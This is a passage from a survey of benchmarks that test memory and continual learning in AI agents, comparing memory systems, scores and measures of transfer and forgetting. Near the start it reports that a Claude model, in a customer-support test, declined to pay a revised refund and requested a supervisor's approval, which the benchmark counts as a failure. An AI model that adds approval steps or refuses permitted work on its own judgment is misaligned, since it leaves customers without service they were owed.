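The 45% figure is probably a little high. A program decided whether the agent had used the value by searching for it in the tool calls. A person who checked 100 cases disagreed with the program in seven, each time because it had missed a real use. "Ignored" is also a loose description, because the agent was often given the old value too and chose that one, or asked the customer which was right. The fault then lies partly with a memory system that presented two values without marking which was current.

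Claude Opus 4.8 failed for a different reason. In a small extra test on customer support, it succeeded in only 75% of the dependent tasks even with a full replay. In the transcripts, it quoted the revised refund correctly but declined to pay it and requested a supervisor's approval instead, because the only evidence for the new amount was its own earlier messages repeating the customer's claim. Many companies would want this, but MERIT counts it as a failure. *When Does Memory Help?* therefore recommends comparing each model's scores with its own under full replay. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 100% with full replay and 75% with retrieval.

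### Filling in a tool call from memory

*Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the arguments of a single tool call. Each task began as a complete call whose arguments came from a long record of conversations. A language model then wrote a request that left those values out, such as one to book "that flight". The researchers kept a task only if another model, given the request but not the record, failed to reconstruct the call. This produced 400 tasks. Experts checked a sample of 200 and judged that 91.3% depended on the record.

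The main score, an F1 out of 100 for the arguments, was 10.0 with no retrieval, 30.7 with the best search method and 53.8 when the agent received exactly the relevant memories. Perfect retrieval thus recovers 23 points but leaves 46 missing, which doesn't really support Shen and colleagues' conclusion that retrieval is the main bottleneck. One large source of error was arguments the user had never specified, for which the agent often made up a value when it should have used the tool's default.

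In the main comparison of memory systems, the agent was told which tool to call. In a separate test where it had to choose from five similar tools, it picked the right one 70% of the time. No call is executed, so an agent can't learn from an error message that an argument is wrong. The tested models are also old, all from the Qwen2.5 family of 2024.

*MEMGYM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that is meant to separate memory from other abilities across several kinds of work. Three of its five tracks reuse existing environments for customer service, programming and websites. The other two are new sets of 1,194 research tasks and 670 programming tasks with questions about code. The same model attempts each task with and without a memory module, and the difference between the scores is the memory gain.

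The designers had to replace real names and numbers in the research tasks with invented ones, because leading models scored 70–85% on the original versions using what they had learned in training. After the change, models without memory scored close to zero.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the gain is "not a clean ablation" of memory, since changing the memory also changes the agent's actions and therefore what it observes. MemGym also mainly tests how well a module condenses the record of one long run. Agents do face this problem, but solving it doesn't require knowledge to persist between sessions.

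### Tests that are too hard to rank memory systems

Huang and colleagues reran MemoryArena's travel and mathematics tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small model, using 11 kinds of memory and the benchmark's own keyword search. On the travel tasks, every method earned 2.6% to 4.0% of the partial credit for satisfying travellers' requests. Yet ten of these methods, with the same model, scored 31% to 65% on LoCoMo, so they do differ in quality.

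Differences between memory systems can disappear from the scores when the agent rarely uses facts correctly. Suppose an agent satisfies a request only if its memory supplies the right fact and it then uses that fact correctly. One memory system supplies the fact 90% of the time and another 50%. If the agent uses facts correctly 90% of the time, the scores are 81% and 45%. If it does so only 4% of the time, they are 3.6% and 2.0%, and a little noise can reverse their order. Differences are also hard to detect on a saturated benchmark, where the scores are all close to the maximum.

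The travel tasks can distinguish between memory methods when the agent is stronger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 89% of the partial credit with its full history in context, and between 12% and 47% with four other kinds of memory, but it completed none of the travel tasks. For hard tasks, partial credit is therefore much more informative than the success rate, and testers need an agent that can do the work when it has the right information.

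Results varied more between methods on the mathematics tasks, from none to nine of 40 solved. But the benchmark's own keyword search solved six, while Huang and colleagues' version solved none. The two versions store and fetch entries differently, which is another reason not to judge a type of memory by one implementation.

### What memory costs

Only 11 of the 52 systems in Huang and colleagues' survey came with any figure for speed or cost, though both can differ greatly between systems. On LoCoMo with Qwen3-8B, a memory that builds a graph of people, things and their relations scored 65% and took 28 seconds per question, including the time to build the graph. Keyword search scored 47% and took a third of a second.

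In MemoryArena, GPT-5-mini took an average of 74 seconds per subtask with its full history in context. The five memory systems took 99 to 133 seconds and didn't complete more tasks in most domains.

MERIT puts a price on the benefit by calculating the least a completed task must be worth for memory to pay for itself:

break-even value = extra cost per session ÷ increase in success rate

On the easiest customer support tasks, a session cost $0.00046 without memory and $0.00066 with the fact store, which raised the success rate on dependent tasks from 0% to 100%. The fact store therefore breaks even if it adds $0.0002 of value per session. A full replay added four times as much cost as the fact store. At these prices, any of the memories is worth having if it works, and an occasional wrong refund would cost far more than the memory. However, the sessions are short, and the cost of a full replay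 grows with every session the agent has to reread.

### Where failures of memory and reasoning stay mixed

Grading actions reveals differences between memory systems that grading answers to questions misses. With Qwen3-32B, the graph memory had the best score on LoCoMo, but it succeeded on only 23.1% of ALFWorld's household tasks, about the same as the 22.4% without memory. A memory that condenses past attempts into short strategies reached 32.1%. The best memory for recalling conversations may therefore not be the best one for acting, although with 134 household tasks, small gaps are weak evidence.

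In both MemoryArena and MERIT, the harness automatically saves each session and fetches memories for the next one. This makes the tests less demanding, because the agent doesn't have to decide what is worth saving or realise partway through a task that it should look something up.

It is also often unclear why an agent failed. He and colleagues tried to find out by giving agents the correct results of all earlier subtasks, with short notes on how to do the work. Success rose from 26% to 42% in mathematics, from 6% to 11% in web search, from 0% to 5% in travel and from 1% to under 3% in shopping. Most failures therefore remained even when the agent had the right facts. He and colleagues point out that perfect memory is hard to define for such tasks because it would include skills as well as facts, so some of the remaining failures could still count as memory failures.

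The travel tasks support the same conclusion. With the full history in context, an agent satisfied 48% of requests that depended on no one else's plans, but only 15% of those at the end of a chain of four dependencies, even when it had got the earlier links in the chain right. The agent either overlooked the relevant plan in a long text or reasoned badly about it, and the score doesn't show which.

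In web search, the agent may not need its earlier sessions. The final session repeats the whole original question, and success on the task depends only on the answer to it. With keyword search as its memory, GPT-5-mini succeeded in 28% of the tasks but got only 9% of the subtasks right, so even in the tasks it solved, it can have got no more than about a third of the subtasks right on average.

Remembering sometimes makes an agent perform worse. In one task, the agent must identify a scientist who named a location and co-wrote a paper with a prize-winning geobiologist. In the first session, the only clue is that the person's first degree came from a different university than their later ones, which is true of many people. One agent answered "Barack Obama", kept that answer through the following sessions, and submitted it at the end with 95% confidence.

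## Streams of related tasks compared with a fresh start

In MemoryArena and MERIT, a later session depends on a particular fact from an earlier one. The tasks in a stream are more loosely connected. An agent could attempt each task from scratch, but it may do better if it has learned from the earlier ones. To measure that benefit, testers also need to run the same agent without the earlier experience.

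### Replaying earlier successes

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *LifelongAgentBench*, assembled 500 database tasks, 500 operating-system tasks and 396 questions about a knowledge graph, which is a database of linked facts. Each task combines several named skills, such as sorting results by a column or changing a file's owner. They calculate how closely two tasks are related from the skills they share:

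relatedness = 2*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the share of the first task's skills that the second task also uses, and *b* is the share of the second task's skills that the first also uses. If the first task uses four skills, the second uses six, and they have three in common, then *a* is 0.75, *b* is 0.5 and the relatedness is 0.6.

The harness deletes the database table or simulated computer after each task, so the agent can carry over only text. Before a new task, the harness adds the agent's most recent successful trajectories to the prompt, a method known as experience replay. The table gives the share of tasks solved with different numbers of trajectories in the prompt.

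| Model and environment | None | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, databases | 19% | 41% | 73% | 75% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, operating system | 43% | 46% | 50% | 50% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge graph | 28% | 35% | 33% | out of memory | out of memory |
| Llama-3.1-70B, databases | 81% | 83% | 86% | 88% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, databases | 82% | 77% | 71% | 72% | out of memory |

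Zheng and colleagues conclude that replay has limited effectiveness, which fits every row but the first. The small Llama model's score on databases quadrupled, but much of the improvement could come from seeing how to format a command and submit an answer, rather than from learning about databases. A single example more than doubled its score, and Qwen2.5-7B, a model of about the same size, solved 74% of these tasks with no examples.

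The scores also vary between experiments. In another comparison, the same small model with 16 trajectories solved 61% of the database tasks instead of 75%. Splitting those trajectories among 16 separate prompts and taking a vote on the answer brought the score back to 75%, with much shorter prompts. The model apparently had trouble using many examples at once.

Asawa and colleagues object that the skills in this benchmark are general. A model that has learned SQL, the standard database language, in training has little left to learn from the stream. The results for the stronger models are consistent with this.

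### Existing datasets put in sequence

*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) turns existing datasets into streams of tasks, including exam questions, tool-calling tasks and the text worlds ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. After each task, the agent learns whether it succeeded and updates its memory. The paper compares more than ten memory methods, including its own, ReMem, which lets the agent prune and reorganise its memory while it works.

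With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ReMem solved 92% of the ALFWorld tasks, a simple baseline that used its history solved 50%, and the basic agent solved 18%. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, ReMem and the basic agent both scored 13%.

The difference makes sense given how much the tasks in each dataset have in common. ALFWorld has six task types and a fixed set of commands, so a stored record of cleaning a cloth is nearly a template for cleaning a plate. The solution to a geometry problem is much less useful for a probability problem. Wei and colleagues found that ReMem's advantage over the history baseline correlated with task similarity across the datasets, at 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

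These correlations are imprecise because there are only about ten datasets. The text worlds have similar tasks, but they also have commands to learn, so similarity may not be the only cause. Still, the pattern supports Asawa and colleagues' argument against chaining unrelated tasks.

### Six streams with something to discover

Asawa and colleagues designed the streams in Continual Learning Bench around hidden structure, or regularities that hold across a stream but aren't in the instructions. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help.

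| Domain | Stream | What the agent can discover | What changes on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 40 questions | what the tables and columns mean | the database, after question 20 |
| Software repair | 19 bug reports | where the relevant code and tests are | the project, after nine reports |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | which channels are in use, including silent ones | more channels become active |
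| Epidemiology | 20 reports on five studies | what affects survival from an invented disease | each study has its own variables and a biased sample |
| Poker | 120 hands | each opponent's fixed strategy | the opponent, four times |
| Sales | 12 yearly forecasts | growth rates and the effects of price | which shop's data the agent sees |

The database stream is the clearest example. The agent answers questions about Amazon products in three categories: electronics, office products and musical instruments. Asawa and colleagues shortened the column names and gave each category its own quirks. Electronics prices are in whole cents, for instance, while the other prices are in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 queries before it answers each question, and a correct answer earns:

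reward = 1 − queries used ÷ 15

A wrong answer earns nothing. Question 8 asks for the number of verified purchases in electronics. An agent that kept its experience could proceed like this:

1. It recalls from earlier questions that "g2" stands for electronics, so the reviews are in the table "g2_reviews".
2. It recalls that the column "vrf" contains 1 for a verified purchase.
3. It runs one query that counts the rows with a 1 in that column, and gets 18,743.
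4. It submits that number and earns 1 − 1/15, or 0.93.

An agent with no experience might need three more queries to find the table and the column. It would then score 1 − 4/15, or 0.73, so experience raises the score by 0.20 on this question.

After question 20, a simulated migration changes the database. One change adds a column of updated electronics prices but leaves the old price column in place. An agent that relies on its notes can still query the old column without getting an error, but the answer will be wrong. Another adds a new table for musical instrument attributes and keeps the old table, with some rows missing and "_legacy" added to its name. To do well, the agent has to notice these changes and replace only the outdated parts of its knowledge. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often held on to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

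The tool-calling suites described earlier never change a tool after the agent has learned to use it, so the migration partly fills that gap. The poker stream tests retention, because two of the three opponents return later.

Two of the other streams fit the design less well. The software stream uses existing bug reports, although they come from the same two projects and each set spans no more than a year. Both projects are public, so a model may already be familiar with them. In the epidemiology stream, the agent never sees a score and can learn only by comparing the studies. The best agent overall showed little gain in either stream.

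### Gain as a share of the room for improvement

The gain on a task, as before, is the stateful reward minus the stateless reward, and a stream's total gain is the sum over its tasks. Raw gains from different streams are hard to compare. Poker rewards are profits per hand, with a maximum of 9.49 times the standard opening bet, while database rewards can't exceed 1. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide by the headroom, which is the most the agent could have gained:

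normalised gain = (average stateful reward − average stateless reward) ÷ (maximum reward − average stateless reward)

Suppose an agent averages 0.40 without its experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.00. Its raw gain is 0.15, which is 25% of its headroom, the 0.60 between its starting score and the maximum. An agent that improves from 0.80 to 0.95 has the same raw gain, but this is 75% of its headroom. Normalising by headroom therefore gives a higher figure for the same raw gain near the maximum, but it also magnifies random errors there.

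Gain alone can favour an agent with a poor starting point, so Asawa and colleagues also report a normalised reward. It uses the same formula, but replaces the agent's own stateless reward with that of GPT-5.4. All systems then have the same reference point, and a system that does worse than stateless GPT-5.4 gets a negative score.

Each stateful system ran five times but each stateless baseline only once, so an unlucky baseline run would make the gain look too large.

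### Full history against memory systems

The systems in these tests stored experience in different ways. The simplest kept the full history in context. Mem0 extracted facts and fetched the ten most relevant ones, a notepad system had the model rewrite its own notes, and ACE updated a playbook of lessons after each task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, kept one long conversation and condensed it when necessary. The costs are averages per stream.

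| Kind of memory | Model | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
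| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% | 16.4% | $7.60 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for the notepad with both models and probably for ACE, which cost over three times as much as the full history. The results don't clearly support it for Mem0, which had the same gain and cost as the full history. Mem0's reward was five points lower, but the margins of error were 6.4 points for Mem0 and 9.1 for the full history.

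Sonnet's notepad results show why both gain and reward are useful measures. The agent learned from the stream, with a respectable gain of 18.2%, but it started from such a low level that its reward was barely above that of GPT-5.4 with no experience.

Streams this short also favor keeping the full history. The longest has 120 hands of poker, whereas months of work would produce a history too long for any context window. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments can be longer. They published these results in June 2026, and newer models may use either kind of memory better.

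Results differed widely between streams, which the averages don't show. Sonnet with its full history learned quickly in the sales stream and steadily in radio monitoring. In the database stream, stateless Sonnet's rewards often fell to zero, so much of the gain from keeping the history came from avoiding failures. Sonnet gained little from its history in the other three streams.

Asawa and colleagues also divided the gain into two parts. Gain on the first task after a change reflects knowledge that survived the change, while gain on the tasks before the next change also reflects recent feedback. GPT-5.4 had almost no gain of the first kind, even with its full history available. It seems to have learned each situation separately instead of carrying general lessons across changes.

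### Machine-learning research with a deadline

Learning can also make an agent faster without making its final work better. Qin and colleagues measured both speed and final quality in Continual AutoResearch, released in November 2026. In each task, an agent gets a dataset and 30 minutes to build the best predictive model it can. It writes code, runs experiments, submits as many solutions as it likes and chooses one as final. Solutions are scored on hidden test data, and the agent never sees the scores.

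The tasks form nine families of three to five. In three families, the agent predicts different things from the same artificial data. Another has equations that become simpler after a change of variables. Three involve forecasting electricity or traffic data, and two involve tables of real data, such as credit records. Agents don't see the names of public datasets, since a model might have memorized a good solution.

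In the stateful runs, the agent keeps its conversation, files and code from one task to the next, while in the stateless runs it starts each task with a new session and an empty workspace. The table compares the two on the 32 tasks that have a predecessor, with scores out of 100. The leads are based on the best solution so far in each run, and the last column is based on the solutions that the agents chose as final.

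| Agent | Minutes to first valid solution (stateful / stateless) | Stateful lead after 7.5 minutes | Stateful lead at the deadline | Difference in final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.5 / 18.7 | +44.6 | +1.7 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7 / 16.3 | +26.7 | +6.9 | +7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4 / 9.2 | +18.9 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.7 / 11.1 | +18.3 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 / 8.5 | +11.4 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
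| Average | | +24.0 | +1.2 | |

The lead of 24.0 points a quarter of the way through mostly reflects how soon an agent submits a valid solution. It is large partly because a run scores zero until it has one. The stateless agents took more than 7.5 minutes on average to produce a valid solution, so many of them probably still had a zero at that point.

Another test by Qin and colleagues, which averaged each run's best score so far over the whole 30 minutes, supports this reading. An agent that reaches 80 points after six minutes and never improves averages 64, while one that reaches 80 after 15 minutes averages 40. Stateful agents averaged between 3.0 points (GPT-5.4) and 21.3 points (Kimi K3) higher. When they started the clock at each run's first valid solution, the advantage nearly disappeared for every agent except Sonnet, which kept 6.6 points.

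Sonnet was also the only agent whose final solutions were clearly better on average, but most of that advantage came from two families. It gained 41.2 points on the equations and 18.5 on energy forecasting, but averaged only about 1 point on the other seven.

Qin and colleagues ran all but one of the agents once under each condition. They repeated the comparison three times for the exception, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its whole-budget advantage varied by up to 7.1 points. The advantages of 20 points or more for Kimi K3 and Sonnet are therefore fairly convincing, but those of 3 to 7.5 points for the other three agents could be due to chance.

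An agent can also find a good solution early and then discard it. On one energy task, the stateful GPT-5.6 Sol adapted its previous model and reached an error of 0.545 within five minutes. It kept tuning the model on the data it could see, then chose a version whose error on the hidden data was 1.049. The stateless agent finished with an error of 0.523.

### Notes from the wrong tasks

Qin and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on written insights alone. Every task in the energy stream began with a new session. In two sets of runs, the agent received cards that an agent had written after earlier tasks, either from the same stream or from unrelated tasks. Each card gave a claim, the evidence for it and the conditions under which it might fail. A third set of runs had no cards.

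| Model | Final score with relevant cards, compared with none | Final score with relevant cards, compared with unrelated ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +14.7 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.0 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.3 | −3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.2 | +1.0 |

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 did better with cards, but unrelated cards helped them about as much as relevant ones. The benefit may come from general advice, such as how to check a forecast on later data. At least some of the unrelated cards were also about forecasting, with data on health and currencies, so they were still of some use to the agent. With only four tasks per model, the experiment can't rule out a modest extra benefit from relevant cards.

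Relevant cards improved the first solution for three of the four models. On a solar power task, the cards suggested a daily pattern plus a correction. One of the GPT models checked the data, found that the daily cycle had a different length from the one in the cards, and adjusted the length. Its first solution had an error of 0.54, compared with 1.41 with unrelated cards. By the end, the errors were 0.41 with relevant cards and 0.48 with unrelated ones.

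Relevant cards can also narrow the search too much. On an energy task, cards that described a very similar dataset named the best approach so far. Sonnet adopted it and had a valid solution after nine minutes, compared with 21 minutes with unrelated cards. But its final error was 0.588, worse than with unrelated cards (0.543) or no cards (0.538).

### Five assignments in the same job

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, covers a much wider range of work. Its 120 tasks represent 89 professional roles, and each task consists of five assignments, called levels. An agent has to pass one level to unlock the next, and levels it never reaches count as failures.

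In one ladder, the agent works for a company whose chips use an old version of an open-source processor design:

1. It compares the old design with the latest one and lists the bug fixes that affect the company's chips.
2. It uses that list to explain why a counter on the chip gives wrong readings.
3. It adapts the fixes to the old design and repeats the tests from level 2.
4. It checks which security fixes matter, without undoing the work from level 3.
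5. It tests an even older chip and writes a notice to customers about the bugs.

Another agent grades the work against a checklist averaging 26.9 items per level, and a level counts as passed only if every item is correct. As with full completion in OSWorld 2.0, one mistake is enough to fail an otherwise good submission.

The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the 600 levels with one submission per level. In a separate run, an agent that failed on its first submission saw which part of the checklist it had failed and could submit again. Opus 5 then passed 47.7% of the levels and completed 28 of the 120 ladders. The median improvement across 17 combinations of model and harness was 5.3 percentage points.

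This improvement measures both revision after feedback and the benefit of a second attempt. It doesn't measure transfer from one level to the next, because the agent keeps its experience in both runs. The published results include no stateless comparison. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that to measure what the agent carries over between ladders, they would need to reset it before each one.

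Even that comparison would miss learning within a ladder, which the pass rates can't establish either. In the run with two submissions, Opus 5 passed 103 first levels, then 68, 47, 40 and 28 at the later levels. It therefore passed 86% of the first levels, and 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the later levels it reached. These rates don't fall steadily, although the checklists nearly double in length. The agent may have benefited from experience, or it may have failed the harder ladders early, leaving easier ones for the later levels.

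The benchmark lets testers start an agent partway up a ladder, with the files it needs from earlier levels already prepared. They could compare an agent that starts at level 3 with one that did the first two levels itself, and give both the same files. Any difference would then come from experience rather than from having the earlier results. Giving both the same files matters because at least 88 of the 120 ladders refer to files from earlier levels, and an agent can use such a file without having learned anything.

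### Reused code, familiarity and insight

If stateful and stateless runs still score differently after enough repetitions, that is good evidence that keeping experience from earlier tasks caused the difference. Both use the same model, tasks and budget, so easier tasks at the end of the stream can't explain it. But the comparison doesn't show which part of what the agent kept was responsible.

Suppose the bookshop agent handles locked orders faster in its second week than it does after a reset. It may have saved a script that releases an order and changes the address. It may have learned which function returns an order number, and so make fewer wasted calls. Or it may have learned that the warehouse locks every order it is packing. Any of these would produce the same gain, but the script and what the agent knows about the functions could become useless if the shop replaced its software, while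 what it learned about packing would still apply.

Reused code explains some of the results. On a forecasting task in Continual AutoResearch, the stateful Sonnet found that the data had the same structure as before and reused its existing program with new settings. Its first solution had an error of 0.53, lower than the 0.60 the stateless agent reached by the end. In the sales stream of Continual Learning Bench, the agent also keeps its files, including any models it has trained. Claude Code captured 65.1% of the headroom there, its highest published figure for a single stream.

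Separating these causes requires runs that keep only one kind of experience, such as the files without the conversation or the conversation without the files. The insight cards are a start, and Qin and colleagues propose testing code, transcripts and insights separately in future work.

Qin and colleagues varied the length of the stream by having GPT-5.4 do the same weather-forecasting task after two, four or six earlier tasks. Its first solution beat a fresh agent's by 3.6, 5.5 and 5.3 points respectively, but its final solution was no better at any length. The early gain levelled off after four tasks, as would be expected if the agent was mainly getting used to the procedure, but with one run per length, the pattern could also be chance.

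## Controlled experiments on which earlier experience helps or harms

Comparing stateful and stateless runs measures the combined effect of all an agent's earlier tasks, but doesn't show whether some helped while others did harm. Several benchmarks from 2026 therefore control what an agent experiences before a test.

### Three measures of transfer

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier tasks on the score for a later one. Backward transfer is the effect of later tasks on the score for an earlier one, and it can be positive or negative. Forgetting is the drop from an agent's best score on an old task to its latest score.

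Suppose the bookshop agent learns to handle refunds, then exchanges, then address changes. After each stage, testers check it on every task it has learned so far. An agent with no experience scores 40% on each of the three.

| After learning | Refunds | Exchanges | Address changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 60% | | |
| Exchanges | 70% | 50% | |
| Address changes | 55% | 60% | 65% |

Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents*, give formulas that average each measure over the tasks it applies to. Here, in percentage points:

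forward transfer = ((50 − 40) + (65 − 40)) ÷ 2 = 17.5

backward transfer = ((55 − 60) + (60 − 50)) ÷ 2 = 2.5

forgetting = ((70 − 55) + (60 − 60)) ÷ 2 = 7.5

Backward transfer is positive even though the agent got worse at refunds, because it improved more on exchanges. The forgetting score still shows the loss. Filling in such a table for 100 tasks would take 5,050 tests, because testers have to repeat every old task after each new one. That is usually too expensive for long agent tasks.

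### The same tasks in a different order

*PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) began with a pilot on task order, which ran four agents with different kinds of memory through 50 tasks from LifelongAgentBench in two orders, three times each. The agent from *CLIN* (2023), which writes cause-and-effect rules from its experience, had the highest average score in one order and the lowest in the other. AWM, which stores reusable workflows, moved from second to first. These ranks don't show how close the scores were, so chance could explain some of the changes.

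A larger experiment had a similar result. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a memory system of the same name, which groups recordings of past runs by workflow and writes a general skill for each group. On tasks from ten environments, the system averaged 44.1% with GPT-4o-mini when similar tasks came together and 39.6% when the order was random. With DeepSeek-V3.2, order also changed the ranking of two rival systems, as ExpeL was 3.2 points ahead of AutoSkill on the grouped tasks and 1.3 points behind on the shuffled ones. A memory system's lead on one sequence of tasks is therefore weak evidence that it is better in general.

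### Histories that mostly help or mostly harm

PATH-Bench goes further by choosing which tasks come before a test. It uses 120 programming tasks from an existing set, BigCodeBench, and 120 tool-calling conversations from WildToolBench. For each set, the procedure is:

1. A model attempts one task alone, then again with another task as a worked example in its prompt. The change in its score is an estimate of how much the second task helps with the first.
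2. Three models repeat this for all 14,280 ordered pairs of tasks. If at least two agree on the direction, the pair counts as helpful, harmful or neutral.
3. The harness tests an agent on one task, the probe, before it has any experience. It then gives the agent five helpful tasks and repeats the probe.
4. The agent works through 100 more tasks, about 70% of them helpful in some runs and 70% harmful in others. The probe returns every 6 to 12 tasks.

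The agent's memory doesn't store its attempts at the probe, so the agent can't look up its previous answer. Yang and colleagues tested eight agents, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, on 50 sequences of each kind, with five runs per sequence. The table gives the average scores over all tasks in the mostly helpful sequences.

| Agent | What it keeps | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | nothing | 70.2% | 42.8% |
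| AutoSkill | written skills | 73.9% | 42.4% |
| MemRL | past interactions, rated by usefulness | 71.0% | 44.4% |
| SkillClaw | written skills | 70.8% | 41.1% |
| HippoRAG-v2 | past trajectories | 70.5% | 41.7% |
| BGE-M3 RAG | past trajectories | 70.0% | 45.5% |
| SimpleMem | compressed guidance | 69.0% | 46.2% |
| CLIN | cause-and-effect rules | 68.9% | 46.3% |
| AWM | workflows | 65.6% | 42.9% |

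AutoSkill led on code but scored 0.4 points below the agent without memory on tool use. That drop is too small to count as clear harm, but the skills evidently didn't help there. CLIN's results were the reverse.

Yang and colleagues conclude that detailed records suit single-turn programming and general rules suit longer tool-calling conversations. The table supports this only loosely, because BGE-M3 RAG, which retrieves whole trajectories, the most detailed kind of record, came third on tool use. The comparison also uses one model and two sets of tasks that differ in many ways, so the difference may not be due to the length of the interaction.

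An agent can also gain from experience and then lose much of the gain. PATH-Bench compares later scores with the first probe to measure forward transfer, and with the second probe, taken after the five helpful tasks, to measure forgetting. An agent that rises from 50% to 70% and then drops to 57% would have 7 points of forward transfer and 13 of forgetting. After mostly harmful histories on code, HippoRAG-v2 had the best forward transfer, 7.0 points, but also 16.2 points of forgetting. AutoSkill kept its gains better, with 6.7 points of forward transfer and 7.9 of forgetting. Some of this forgetting may be noise, because the formula counts every fall below the second probe without subtracting rises.

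One remedy is to have a model keep, summarise or discard each retrieved memory before the agent uses it. In a test of three agents, this reduced forgetting in every condition, by up to 16.8 points. But it lowered AutoSkill's average score on code by two to three points, so a filter can also discard useful experience.

### Do the labels predict what happens?

The labels come from putting one worked example in a prompt, whereas an agent may turn many tasks into rules or skills. Yang and colleagues tested whether the labels hold for several examples at once. Putting 3 to 12 helpful programming tasks in the prompt raised the score on another task by 8.8 to 13.7 points. Harmful tasks lowered it by 9.9 to 15.9 points, and random ones raised it by at most 3.9. This is good evidence that the labels predict the effect of examples in a prompt.

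They also tested the agents on matched programming sequences that shared a probe. All eight agents scored higher on the probe after five helpful tasks. After five harmful tasks, four agents scored lower, including BGE-M3 RAG, which dropped 14.7 points, but the other four still improved. Three of the four that improved store rules or skills instead of whole trajectories. An example that misleads a model when shown in full may still contain a useful general lesson.

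The results for long sequences are harder to interpret. On code, six of the eight agents had higher forward transfer after mostly harmful histories than after mostly helpful ones, the opposite of what one would expect from the labels. The researchers sampled the two kinds of sequence separately, so differences between the probe tasks could explain this. On tool use, three agents did about as well or better on the probe after mostly harmful histories. The labels are therefore more convincing for short programming sequences than for the rest of the benchmark.

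Even with perfect labels, the probe would be the same task each time. Its scores show whether intervening experience changes an agent's ability to do that task, which is useful for studying forgetting, but not whether the agent can apply what it learned to a task it hasn't seen.

### Teaching a method and testing it on new inputs

*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on new cases while varying the help they receive beforehand. It has 50 single-step computation tasks in the style of Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. Each task has a teaching input and a test input, and the same method solves both. In one condition, the agent attempts the teaching input, sees the correct answer, and then gets the test input. In another, it also receives an explanation and working code. In the third, it receives no teaching.

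| Model | Correct after answer, explanation and code | Correct after answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 94.0% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.0% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64.0% | 32.0% |

The comparison separates using a supplied method, which Qwen did very well, from working one out, which it did poorly. The test doesn't require memory, since the lesson stays in the context. An agent with the code may need to do little more than run it on a different input. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the explanation and how much from the code.

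Attempts that ran out of time count as wrong, so the low scores also reflect unfinished work. On tasks that GPT-5.4 answered in all three conditions, it got 56.5% right with no teaching, 73.9% after seeing the answer and 95.7% after the full lesson, but these tasks may be easier than the ones it didn't finish. The answer alone probably helps because an agent can use it to check its program.

Another part of AhaBench tests whether solving mysteries makes an agent better at questioning. The agent reads an incomplete story, asks up to 20 questions and explains what happened. It earns up to 100 points for its explanation and efficiency. Cheng and colleagues compared its scores on the same story with and without six other mysteries beforehand. Qwen improved by 12.6 points, from 24.5 to 37.1 (95% confidence interval 7.4 to 20.0). For the other four models, the confidence interval for the change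 in score included zero.

Qwen's result is one of the clearer cases of transfer to a new problem, though the set contains only seven stories, each in four languages. It is less clear what transferred, because the agent received the official solution, a model dialogue and its own score after each earlier mystery. It may have learned to ask better questions, or to give explanations as complete as the grader requires.

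### Writing skills down and combining earlier work

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent benefits more from experience when it turns that experience into written procedures. It uses five streams of 100 subtasks each, in law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. Each stream moves from easier to harder tasks that share some skills. After each subtask, the agent gets feedback and can create or revise skills in a library. In the independent runs, the harness clears the agent's history and library before every subtask.

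Sequential runs scored higher in 13 of 15 combinations of model and subject. The average gain was 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. To isolate the effect of the library, Guan and colleagues added runs that kept the context and feedback but had no skill library. They did this for two models in three subjects:

| What the agent kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.469 |
| Context and feedback | 0.585 |
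| Context, feedback and a skill library | 0.582 |

On average, the library did not improve results. It helped somewhat on questions that required an exact answer, where agents with a library did better in five of six comparisons and equally well in the other. On open-ended work, agents did better without a library in five of six comparisons. Written procedures may help an agent repeat a precise format but make it too rigid when a task allows many good answers.

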